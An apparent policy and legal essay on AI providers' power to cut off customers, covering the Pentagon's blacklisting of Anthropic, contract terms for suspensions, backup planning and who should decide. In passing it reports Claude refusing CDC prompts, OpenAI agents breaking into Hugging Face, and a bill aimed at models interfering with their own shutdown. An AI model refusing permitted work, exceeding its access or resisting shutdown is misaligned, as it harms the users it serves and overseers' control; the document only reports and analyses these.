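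Katsas also relied on Claude's trained refusals of certain tasks, which the finding about contractual limits doesn't cover. These refusals had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. In 2025, for example, Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave this incident little weight because the agency was using the commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. But a trained refusal takes effect without anyone at Anthropic knowing about it, so it could interrupt an operation in a way that a contract clause can't. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly.

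The department tests each model and could look for such refusals before using it. Katsas answered that the department can't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". Each new version brings new training and possibly new refusals, and no test covers every request a soldier might make. That is a good reason to be careful with any AI model, but a weaker reason to exclude Claude, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

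Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", in a list that begins with sabotage, should mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive. On her reading, the act doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats.

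The dissent is more convincing on this point. Every developer that trains a model to refuse help with nerve agents is shaping its product "so as to" deny a function, and Congress can hardly have meant to treat them all as supply chain risks. The majority can reply that the secretary must still find an exclusion necessary for national security. That requirement matters, but courts are reluctant to second-guess such a finding.

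The two courts also disagreed about what provoked the government. Lin pointed to the insults in the announcements and to Michael's complaints about Anthropic's conduct in the press. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Lin was also reviewing the president's order and the ban on contractors, which are much harder to explain as purchasing decisions.

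The two courts also treated the lack of a hearing differently. Lin thought that advance notice would have let Anthropic correct the department's mistake about the company's access to deployed models. The majority in Washington held that the need for speed justified a hearing afterwards. Anthropic got the supporting materials on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth rejected its request for reconsideration on 3 June. The majority reasoned that because the company had lost that challenge, it couldn't show that an earlier one would have helped.

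Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

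For now, a supplier that refuses an "any lawful use" clause risks more than the contract under discussion, because the 2018 act also lets the department bar its contractors from using that supplier in their work for the department. The exact scope of such a bar is unclear. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for a national security system under a general licence. But those assurances concerned the designation that Lin later set aside, so contractors would be unwise to rely on them for the one that survives. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty.

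### Who should decide what the military may do

The department's best argument is that elected officials should decide the limits on how it uses AI. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier added its own limits, an operation that used software from five companies would have to satisfy five private policies as well as the law. Some of those limits would be unclear in borderline cases. For example, a ship's defences may fire automatically at incoming missiles, and a commander needs to know beforehand whether a supplier would call it lethal autonomous warfare if they fired at a crewed aircraft.

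Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because nobody should have to telephone a software company during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sided with the government, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company selling a "mission-critical" system while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

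Anthropic replies that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". A lawful use can still be a terrible idea if the equipment isn't reliable enough for it. Anthropic also offered repeatedly to help the department move to another supplier, which seems inconsistent with trying to seize a veto over military operations.

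This argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which is a point about reliability. But its main concern was that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency can buy location data on millions of people, and until recently it had too few analysts to study them all. That is a sensible concern about the law, but Congress normally decides how to address it. A company can still refuse to take part on moral grounds, as Anthropic also did, without claiming to know more about its product than the customer does.

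The two positions are compatible as long as each side can walk away. Anthropic can then give up the sale to keep its principles, and the department can buy from someone else without losing any authority. Hegseth said there were "many other vendors". The conflict would be much harder to resolve if only one company's model were good enough, or if every leading developer insisted on the same two limits, because a refusal would then determine what the military could do. The department could argue that it needs stronger powers for that situation, but it didn't face that situation in February.

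### Microsoft, OpenAI and the off switch

Microsoft faced a similar problem in 2025 and could still cut off access. In August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company said that it hadn't looked at the customer's content, but that its business records supported parts of the report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. In September it disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but kept providing cybersecurity services to the country.

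Microsoft knew almost as little as Anthropic about what its customer was doing, and it learned about the surveillance from a newspaper. But it ran the servers, so it could check its records and act on what it found. Its action probably had little effect on the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands soon after the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

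OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won the business.

OpenAI's approval rule for national security work, introduced in November, lets the company refuse a use at the start instead of having to discover a violation on a classified network afterwards. But its approval could be as broad as "any lawful use" without the public ever knowing.

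A government could also accept a supplier's limits but remove the supplier's power to cut off service over them. OpenAI's general federal terms of April 2026, which dropped policy violations as a ground for suspension, come close to this. A soldier using the model would then have no reason to fear that OpenAI would suspend access over a disputed clause, though the model could still refuse a request. Lin found that Anthropic had no way to turn off Claude Gov, so the department already had that protection.

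## Drafting better cut-off terms and preparing for a cut-off

Few customers have the Pentagon's bargaining power, so an ordinary firm depends on the provider's standard terms and its own preparation for losing access. Cloud computing companies were suspending business customers long before AI providers were, and both AI providers and their customers can learn from those companies' contracts and mistakes.

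### Named grounds or a general power

If a provider lists its grounds for suspension, customers can work out what might get them suspended, and an arbitrator can check the decision against the list. But nobody can list every kind of attack in advance. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement comes closest to a closed list. It gives three grounds, though one of them is any breach of any policy.

The terms of Google Cloud, through which businesses can buy Google's Gemini models, include a reasonable provision for unforeseen cases. They allow Google to suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its services, its infrastructure or other customers (Google Cloud, 2025). This is broad, but Google has to identify something it is protecting, whereas SpaceXSI's clause on remedial action has no such requirement.

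### Warning the customer first

Graduated sanctions suit honest customers, who can often fix a problem within hours of hearing about it. But they also give a dishonest customer time to finish what it was doing. Anthropic's list of sanctions starts with a warning, which Anthropic can skip.

Google Cloud goes further. When it learns that a customer is violating its acceptable use policy, it must notify the customer and ask them to correct the violation. It may suspend the service only if the customer hasn't done so within 24 hours. A 2026 summary by ConductAtlas still lists this rule.

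However, violating the acceptable use policy also breaches section 3.3 of Google's terms, and a separate clause lets Google suspend immediately for any breach of that section, "notwithstanding" the 24-hour rule. Read literally, the terms never require Google to wait. A customer would answer that this reading can't be right because the 24-hour rule would then have no effect. Anyone copying the rule should state which clause takes precedence.

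The drafter must also provide for breaches that nobody can fix, such as publishing stolen data. In September 2026, ConductAtlas recorded a change that lets Google terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's material breach can't be cured. The exception makes sense, but it needs examples of incurable breaches, or a provider could describe almost any past conduct as one.

### Suspending one user before the whole firm

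Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI must give the customer a chance to act before it closes one employee's account, but not before it suspends the whole firm's access.

One more sentence would fix this by requiring OpenAI to try the individual account first unless the firm itself seems to be involved. The main drawback is that a guilty employee might hear about the request and delete evidence. The provider must also be able to tell users apart, which is difficult when thousands of people reach the model through one API key. A firm that wants this protection should include an anonymous user identifier in every API call.

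### Having a person check before a lockout

In July 2018, after a customer complained publicly about a cut-off, Google Cloud announced new procedures in *Improving our account management policies to better support customers*. According to 9to5Google, Google would no longer automatically suspend established customers for suspected fraud if they paid offline, and would delay suspending established online customers. All other customers would get a second human review before being suspended.

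In *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) describe how, on 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google wrongly suspended the account of their company, Railway, which hosts other firms' software. The action also suspended many other accounts, and Google didn't contact customers beforehand. Google may not have broken its 2018 promises, since they concerned fraud and the reason for the 2026 action isn't public. But it made those promises in a blog post, and the suspension clause in its 2025 terms doesn't mention human review. A provider that means to keep such a promise should put it in the contract.

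The expense is manageable if the promise covers only organisations. Suppose a provider's software flags 2,000 organisations a month and a reviewer spends half an hour on each. The reviews would take 1,000 hours a month, the work of about six full-time employees, and cost $50,000 at $50 an hour. Preventing two lockouts a month like the $48,000 one worked out earlier would save more than the reviews cost. But the savings would go to customers while the provider paid the reviewers, so the provider has little financial reason to offer the review unless customers demand it.

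### Giving reasons and answering appeals

Anthropic already has to describe the breach when it terminates a business contract over one, and adding a few words to its terms would extend that duty to suspensions. Google Cloud will tell a suspended customer the basis for most immediate suspensions, but only if the customer asks, and the explanation can contain little detail. In *Default Gemini Project suspended* (2026), a developer complained of a suspension for a "generic ToS/AUP violation".

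The notice should name the rule, the approximate dates and the accounts concerned, and say whether a person reviewed the evidence. It can leave out the signals that led to the flag.

The closest thing to a deadline for appeals is in Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ*, which promises a team member will reply within two business days. The developer with the suspended Gemini project received the same promise on 2 June 2026 and was still waiting more than three weeks later.

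A provider can also reply quickly without reviewing the appeal. SSLMate, a web security company, appealed a Google Cloud suspension and two days later got an automated email confirming the suspension. Google restored the service after SSLMate's founder wrote about it on social media, CIO Influence reported. A useful deadline therefore needs to require a human decision and carry some consequence if the provider misses it. Abusers could flood the appeals team to make it miss deadlines, so a provider might limit the guarantee to paying organisations whose identity it has verified.

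### Acting first in an emergency

A provider sometimes has to suspend access first and review the decision afterwards, but the emergency exception should be narrow, because a provider in a hurry will be tempted to use it when there is no emergency. OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to keep a suspension narrow in a Security Emergency. An older Google clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Emergency Security Issues Clause in Contracts*, is firmer because it limits an emergency suspension to the "minimum extent required, and of the minimum duration".

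Neither clause requires anyone to look at the decision again afterwards, as European market regulators must after an emergency order. A clause that adds this and the other protections might read:

> Provider may suspend Customer if it reasonably believes that Customer is breaching the Usage Policy. Before suspending, a Provider employee will review the evidence. Provider will then notify Customer of the rule, dates and accounts concerned and give Customer two business days to respond, correct the breach or suspend the users responsible. If waiting would risk serious harm, Provider may suspend first, but no more widely than necessary, and will complete the review and send the notice within 24 hours. An employee who did not make the original decision will decide any appeal within two business days. If Provider misses a deadline, it will restore access until it decides.

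A provider's lawyers would probably object most to the last sentence, since a missed deadline could reopen a dangerous account. They could exclude emergencies from it and offer a fee credit for each day of delay instead. The credit would be a weaker remedy, but delay would still cost the provider money.

### What a customer should do, in order

A firm should start by listing the tasks that would stop if it lost each provider. The list has to include tasks that rely on software bought from other companies, because a customer service bot and a contract-review tool from different vendors may both run on Claude.

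Railway's outage shows how easily a company can miss its dependence on one provider. Railway ran customers' software on its own machines and on Amazon's cloud as well as Google's. The machines outside Google kept working, but Railway's network relied on a system hosted at Google to find them, so once the stored routes expired, customers' software became unreachable in every region. Google restored access to the account ten minutes after Railway identified the problem, but the outage lasted about eight hours because disks, servers and networking had to recover separately. An AI customer could make the same mistake by keeping a spare model but storing its prompts and instructions only in the main provider's workspace.

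Next, the firm should negotiate notice and time to cure. Providers can accept a cure period, as Google does with 24 hours and SpaceXSI with two business days. A small firm may have no say over the terms, but it can compare the terms that come with each way of buying a model. Gemini bought through Google Cloud comes with the 24-hour rule, while Google's general API terms don't guarantee a chance to cure. The firm also needs to make sure someone reads the notice, because Google emails the address used to create the project, which may belong to an engineer who has left.

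An AI customer should also regularly export its conversation histories, prompts, test questions and any data it used to customise a model, and keep the backups outside the provider's systems. OpenAI deletes a business customer's content within 30 days of termination, subject to a few exceptions, so a firm disputing a ban could lose its files before the dispute ends. During the Railway outage, customers couldn't reach their own database backups, according to InfoQ (2026). UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with 615,000 members, fared better after the deletion described in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), partly because it kept backups with another company.

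The firm should also separate administrator and billing access, so that one flag or one absent employee can't lock it out of everything. In *Urgent* (2026), a developer reported that a flag on one experimental AI project had locked them out of their entire Google Cloud console. The customer in the 2018 dispute worried that Google might need the card holder while that person was on leave and unreachable for three days. At least two people should be able to prove who pays the bill, and experiments shouldn't share an account with the systems customers rely on.

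A spare account with the same provider is a poor backup because a banned firm would not be allowed to use it. Buying Claude through a cloud company helps when capacity is short, as it did for Windsurf, but after a ban it could count as evasion. To prepare for a ban, a firm needs a model from a different company.

Last, the firm should test that second model on real work, perhaps every three months. Instructions written for Claude may work badly on Gemini, and it's better to find that out before a cut-off. The firm also has to read the second provider's usage policy. If one company's classifier flags a toxicology laboratory, another's may well flag it too.

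### What the EU requires of banks

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have to do much of this by law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to keep a register of their contracts for computing services and, before signing one for a critical or important function, to consider whether they could easily replace the supplier.

For those functions, a bank also needs a documented exit plan that it tests sufficiently and reviews periodically. The plan must let the bank leave without disrupting its business, limiting its regulatory compliance or harming its service to clients. It must also identify alternatives and explain how the bank would move its data. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) reads the detailed rules as requiring a separate plan for each contract.

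The contract must set minimum notice periods for termination and provide for the return of data in an easily accessible format. For a critical or important function, it must also include an "adequate transition period" during which the supplier keeps providing the service. An AI tool used to tidy up memos probably doesn't perform a critical function, but one used to decide which payments to stop for fraud might.

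DORA gives a bank a good negotiating argument, because the bank can tell Anthropic that it may not lawfully sign the standard terms for such a function. The bank also needs to read the suspension clause, because a six-month transition period does little to protect it if the provider can keep the contract in force and suspend access the same day. The bank should ask for the transition period to cover suspensions too, except in emergencies.

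A bank can have good contract clauses and still be unable to leave its AI provider. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* makes this point about firms that treat a termination right as an exit plan. A bank that has never run its fraud checks on another model doesn't know whether it could switch.

### When the cut-off is itself dangerous

If Claude is steering a warehouse robot when Anthropic suspends the account, someone could get hurt. Anthropic's usage policy addresses this risk with rules for equipment that could cause injury when it acts on Claude's output without human approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also "stop or hold a safe state" if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic is lost. Limits such as those on speed, force or dose must come from the equipment or a separate controller, not from the model.

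The words "hold a safe state" matter because stopping isn't always safe. A hoist should keep gripping its load. A pump delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure may need to continue at the last safe dose and alert a nurse. The customer has to work out the safe state for each machine before connecting Claude.

The robot can also lose the model's help while the connection still works. A classifier might block a single request while the robot is moving, or pass it to a weaker model. The robot should treat a refusal or an unexpected change of model the same way it treats a lost connection.

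Anthropic exempts systems that only monitor equipment, but losing one can also be dangerous. If Claude checks readings for signs of a gas leak and Anthropic suspends the account, workers might assume that no alarm means no leak. The monitoring system should raise an alarm when Claude stops responding.

The rule makes the customer solely responsible, and Anthropic doesn't promise to check whether an account controls machinery before suspending it. A provider could ask such customers to register an emergency contact and phone that person before suspending the account, unless an attack is under way. This would take little work because few customers connect a model to machinery such as a hoist.

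### Whether a second provider is worth paying for

Suppose the firm with 60 employees could keep a standby provider for $6,000 a year, and the standby would prevent the whole $48,000 loss from a two-day lockout. The standby pays for itself if the yearly chance of a lockout is above 12.5% (6,000 ÷ 48,000), or one lockout every eight years on average.

The result is sensitive to how well the standby works. The second row below assumes that switching takes half a day and that employees then work at 80% of their normal rate. The third adds $1,600 for two employees to spend half a day testing the standby four times a year.

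| Assumption | Yearly cost | Loss avoided | Break-even chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect standby | $6,000 | $48,000 | 12.5% |
| Slow switch, 80% output | $6,000 | $28,800 | 20.8% |
| The same, with testing | $7,600 | $28,800 | 26.4% |

The sum also leaves out reasons to spend more, such as missed deadlines and clients who leave, because it includes only idle wages. A lockout of ten working days would cost $240,000 in wages, and a perfect standby would then pay off even if the yearly chance of such a lockout were just 2.5%. The standby would also help during ordinary outages, which are probably much more common than suspensions. A firm that a long lockout could bankrupt should be willing to pay more than the average loss suggests.

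Providers don't publish the chance of a lockout, which is the number a firm most needs. A firm that can't justify $6,000 could still open a pay-as-you-go account with another provider, keep its prompts and data outside both services, and test switching once a year. The main expense would be a day or two of staff time.

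## Choosing who should hold the power to cut off

A standby model makes a cut-off less disruptive for the customer, but the provider still decides when to impose one. The customer, a regulator or a court could make that decision instead, or at least check the provider's.

In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) studied 1,213 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system did harm or nearly did. The system was halted in only 241 of them. Of those halts, 76 came from companies' own decisions, 58 from government agencies, 41 from courts, 34 from platforms and cloud firms, and 32 from automatic cut-offs inside the system. In 340 of the other 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the remaining 632, nobody had both the legal authority and the technical means to stop it.

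Two language models did most of the coding and agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases. A bigger limitation is that Perez covered who stopped harmful systems but left out who wrongly stopped harmless ones. His figures can therefore show missed dangers, but not whether giving someone more power would produce more cases like Belo's.

### The provider

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, argued early on that providers should keep control of access. Some dangers appear only after release, and a company that hosts its model can choose a response to fit each one, from restricting a single user to shutting the model down. In their invented example, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and people start using automated agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back a limit for everyone except pre-approved customers,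 such as emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues wanted providers to write these powers into their contracts so that customers would expect them.

Providers aren't always the first to notice misuse, though. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. Perez recounts that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

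Providers also have mixed motives. They lose revenue when they cut off a good customer, but may gain when they cut off a rival. O'Brien and colleagues worried mainly that providers would be reluctant to act, since a company that withdraws a dangerous model may fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

### The customer

The customer usually knows best what the work is for. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) gives the example of a national payments operator that uses another company's hosted model to sort disputed transactions. The financial regulator expects the operator to validate and monitor the model, and holds the operator's board accountable. The operator knows how to recognise a wrongly held payment and what would happen if the model became unavailable in the middle of the day, but the model's provider may know neither.

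*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch" for users of AI agents. Revoking an agent's authority would also cancel the credentials of any sub-agents it had given work to. Few people would object to a customer stopping its own agent, but letting the customer prevent the provider from stopping it is much more controversial.

The US government has sought that kind of protection for itself. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), procurement rules in development would require AI vendors to grant the government irrevocable rights to lawful use. Courts and voters can at least hold a government to account for how it uses these rights. Giving the same rights to every business would be reckless, because a firm running scams would get to judge whether its own use was lawful.

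### The regulator

Representative Ted Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", as *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* reports. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has not become law. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a large AI company to take proportionate action after a serious incident, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths. Disobeying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

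OpenAI and Anthropic both accept a larger public role but disagree about how much power to give the government. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules. Under OpenAI's plan, however, a federal body would test models before release but couldn't block them, and a company could release a model if its tests ran late. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) includes options for restricting models, even those already in use. Khan warns that the testing requirement would be effective only if the testing body had enough staff and tools to keep up.

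These proposals mostly concern whole models and catastrophic risks, so they would do little for a firm in Belo's position. Lieu's bill does cover individual accounts, but in a worrying way. It would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the secretary identified as likely to violate the law or the company's terms of service. After a serious incident, the secretary could order such a suspension, perhaps based on a vague company rule that Congress never voted on. The bill lets the company, but not the user, petition against the order.

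### The court or independent body

The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, calls in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* for independent judicial bodies to decide who is responsible for illegal content. But courts are slow, so a faster outside body could hear ordinary appeals.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about social media posts, is the best-known model. A founding member defends it in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Its rulings on individual cases bind Meta, and it recently overturned the removal of an anti-scam video posted by Taiwanese authorities. The writer admits that Meta chose many of the first members and still provides all its funding. The board now recruits its own members, and the writer wants an industry-wide fund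 to pay for similar bodies.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that such bodies can make enforcement fairer but can't justify a company's power to write the rules. He writes that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". For example, under Anthropic's old ban on lobbying, even an independent tribunal would have had to uphold the suspension of an honest charity for writing to a minister.

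### Comparing the four

| | Provider | Customer | Regulator | Court or appeal body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes | Minutes, for its own use | Hours in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | Days to years |
| Information | Patterns across accounts | Purpose and consequences of the work | Can demand evidence, but relies heavily on the provider | What the parties submit |
| Conflict of interest | Revenue, rivals, liability | Judges its own conduct | Political pressure | Low, if neither side selects or funds it |
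| Accountability | Contract and reputation | Law and its own regulators | Statute, courts and elections | Published reasons and further appeal |
| Consistency across providers | Low | Low | High, if one rule covers all | Improves as decisions accumulate |
| Reach over downloaded weights | Very little | Its own copy | Companies it can identify | Defendants it can identify |

Consistency doesn't guarantee good decisions. Perez describes Chinese technical requirements under which a service suspends a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. This rule is clearer than anything Anthropic tells its customers about its thresholds, but it would also suspend a historian who pastes in five banned documents in a day.

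Nobody has much control over downloaded weights. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their plan because they considered restrictions on them "largely unenforceable". Regulators have a little more control when the weights are held by a company they can find. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. But the commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, and weights are easy to copy.

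### Which mistake is worse

People who disagree about who should decide often worry about different mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues were thinking about catastrophes, while Suzor's work on social media was about ordinary users losing their accounts.

Let *p* be the chance that a firm is breaking a rule, *H* the harm that suspending it would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that suspending it would cause if it is innocent. Suspension does more good than harm on average when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* must be above *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

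If a two-day lockout costs $48,000, as estimated earlier, a suspension to prevent a $10 million attack is justified when the chance of a real violation is above about 0.5%. If the suspected violation is a misleading press release that would do $20,000 of harm, the chance has to be above 71%. A classifier whose flags are right 16% of the time is accurate enough for the first case but far too inaccurate for the second.

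If an outside reviewer could end a wrongful lockout after one day, the cost would fall to $24,000 and the threshold for the press release would fall to 55%, so the provider could reasonably act on weaker evidence. The calculation leaves out milder responses, such as blocking a single answer.

### Whether competition protects customers

In a competitive market, a provider that suspends too many honest firms should lose business. This pressure probably protects large customers, who can negotiate and keep a second model ready. It protects smaller customers less, because they can't compare providers' lockout rates the way they compare prices.

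Having several suppliers doesn't help if one government can cut them all off. After the order against Fable 5, Hyland-Wood and Perrin argued that Australia should avoid depending on suppliers from a single jurisdiction. A Sydney hospital might have contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but all three are subject to American export law. An open model on the hospital's own servers would keep working, though the hospital would have to maintain it and nobody outside could stop the model's misuse.

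Competition also does little to ensure that providers cut off dangerous customers. The fear of losing business discourages a provider from suspending a lucrative customer it has good reason to suspect, just as it does from suspending an innocent laboratory. Other customers have little reason to punish a provider for being too lenient with someone else.

### Letting the provider act first

The provider could keep the power to suspend access immediately but lose the final say. Anthropic's framework suggests a version of this for governments, in which an agency could impose an emergency restriction on a model that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic could accept the same limit on its own suspensions, so that a customer would get access back after, say, five days unless an outside reviewer agreed with the suspension.

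Lieu's bill and Anthropic's proposal differ in what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline. Under the bill, a company has 48 hours to petition against an order, and the petition fails if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. Under Anthropic's proposal, a restriction ends unless a court upholds it. An overworked reviewer would therefore leave innocent companies cut off under the bill, and might leave dangerous models running under Anthropic's proposal.

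An outside body couldn't hear all of the roughly 2,200 appeals Anthropic receives a day, but it could start with those from paying organisations and hear a random sample of the rest. It could also approve specialists in advance, as Longpre and colleagues proposed for safety researchers. A toxicology laboratory would then have to explain its work only once, before a classifier flagged it.

### A legal minimum for private terms

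A statute could let providers choose their own rules but require them to name the rule they are enforcing, give reasons and have a second person review a disputed suspension. Abiri adds public rulebooks, stable records of changes, published timelines and remedies that correct bad rules as well as individual decisions. If 50 hospitals won appeals over a ban on "unsolicited safety testing", for example, the provider would have to rewrite the ban.

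The case for a legal minimum is strongest for ordinary business accounts. It would spread the cost of careful review across the industry, so a provider that hired reviewers wouldn't be at a disadvantage. Small developers might need simpler requirements. A legal minimum would not make providers' rules uniform, and a provider could still follow every step and reach a bad decision. It would therefore work best with some outside review.

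### Stronger duties for critical uses

Some customers need more than a fair procedure. Perez wants the law to require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running when AI systems fail or someone stops them, enough to triage patients or authorise payments, for example. The provider would also need to know which accounts belong to these customers. Otherwise it couldn't exempt a hospital from a general restriction, as in O'Brien and colleagues' example.

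Customers could register critical uses, but attackers would then have a good reason to steal a registered account. Registration should therefore guarantee a planned handover, not immunity from suspension.

Governments would need a separate procedure for withdrawing whole models. In its legal analysis of the Fable 5 order, Just Security warned that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off directives to use. Perez proposes emergency orders that state their reasons, specify the conditions for restoring service, and expire after a short period unless the agency shows a continuing need. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes further and proposes certificates that authorities could revoke through a log visible to regulators, insurers and operators. A hospital would learn immediately that its model had lost its certificate, but a mistaken revocation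 would reach operators just as fast.

### Evidence that would favour each answer

The case for leaving decisions with providers would be much stronger if a random audit found that they wrongly suspended very few paying organisations and corrected those mistakes within hours. Independent reviewers could test the case for an outside body by re-examining several hundred appeals that a provider had rejected. A new institution might not be worth its cost if they overturned 2% of those rejections, but at 20% it would be hard to justify leaving the final decision to the provider.

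Anthropic's plan to send misuse flags to some large customers could provide a way to test how far to trust those customers. A customer's security team and outside reviewers could judge the same flags without seeing each other's answers. If the customer often cleared conversations that the reviewers considered dangerous, the provider would need to keep the power to overrule that customer.

The best evidence for giving regulators the power to cut off access would be a record of finishing urgent evaluations on time and publishing reasons that outside experts could check. Perez's data give some support for expanding regulators' legal powers. He found that the missing element was mainly legal in 506 of the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but unavailable. But he counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, which accounts for part of that result. The missing element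 was legal in only 20% of cases involving physical harm and 14% of those involving autonomous systems. In most of these cases, giving a regulator the power to order a stop would achieve little until someone built a way to carry it out.
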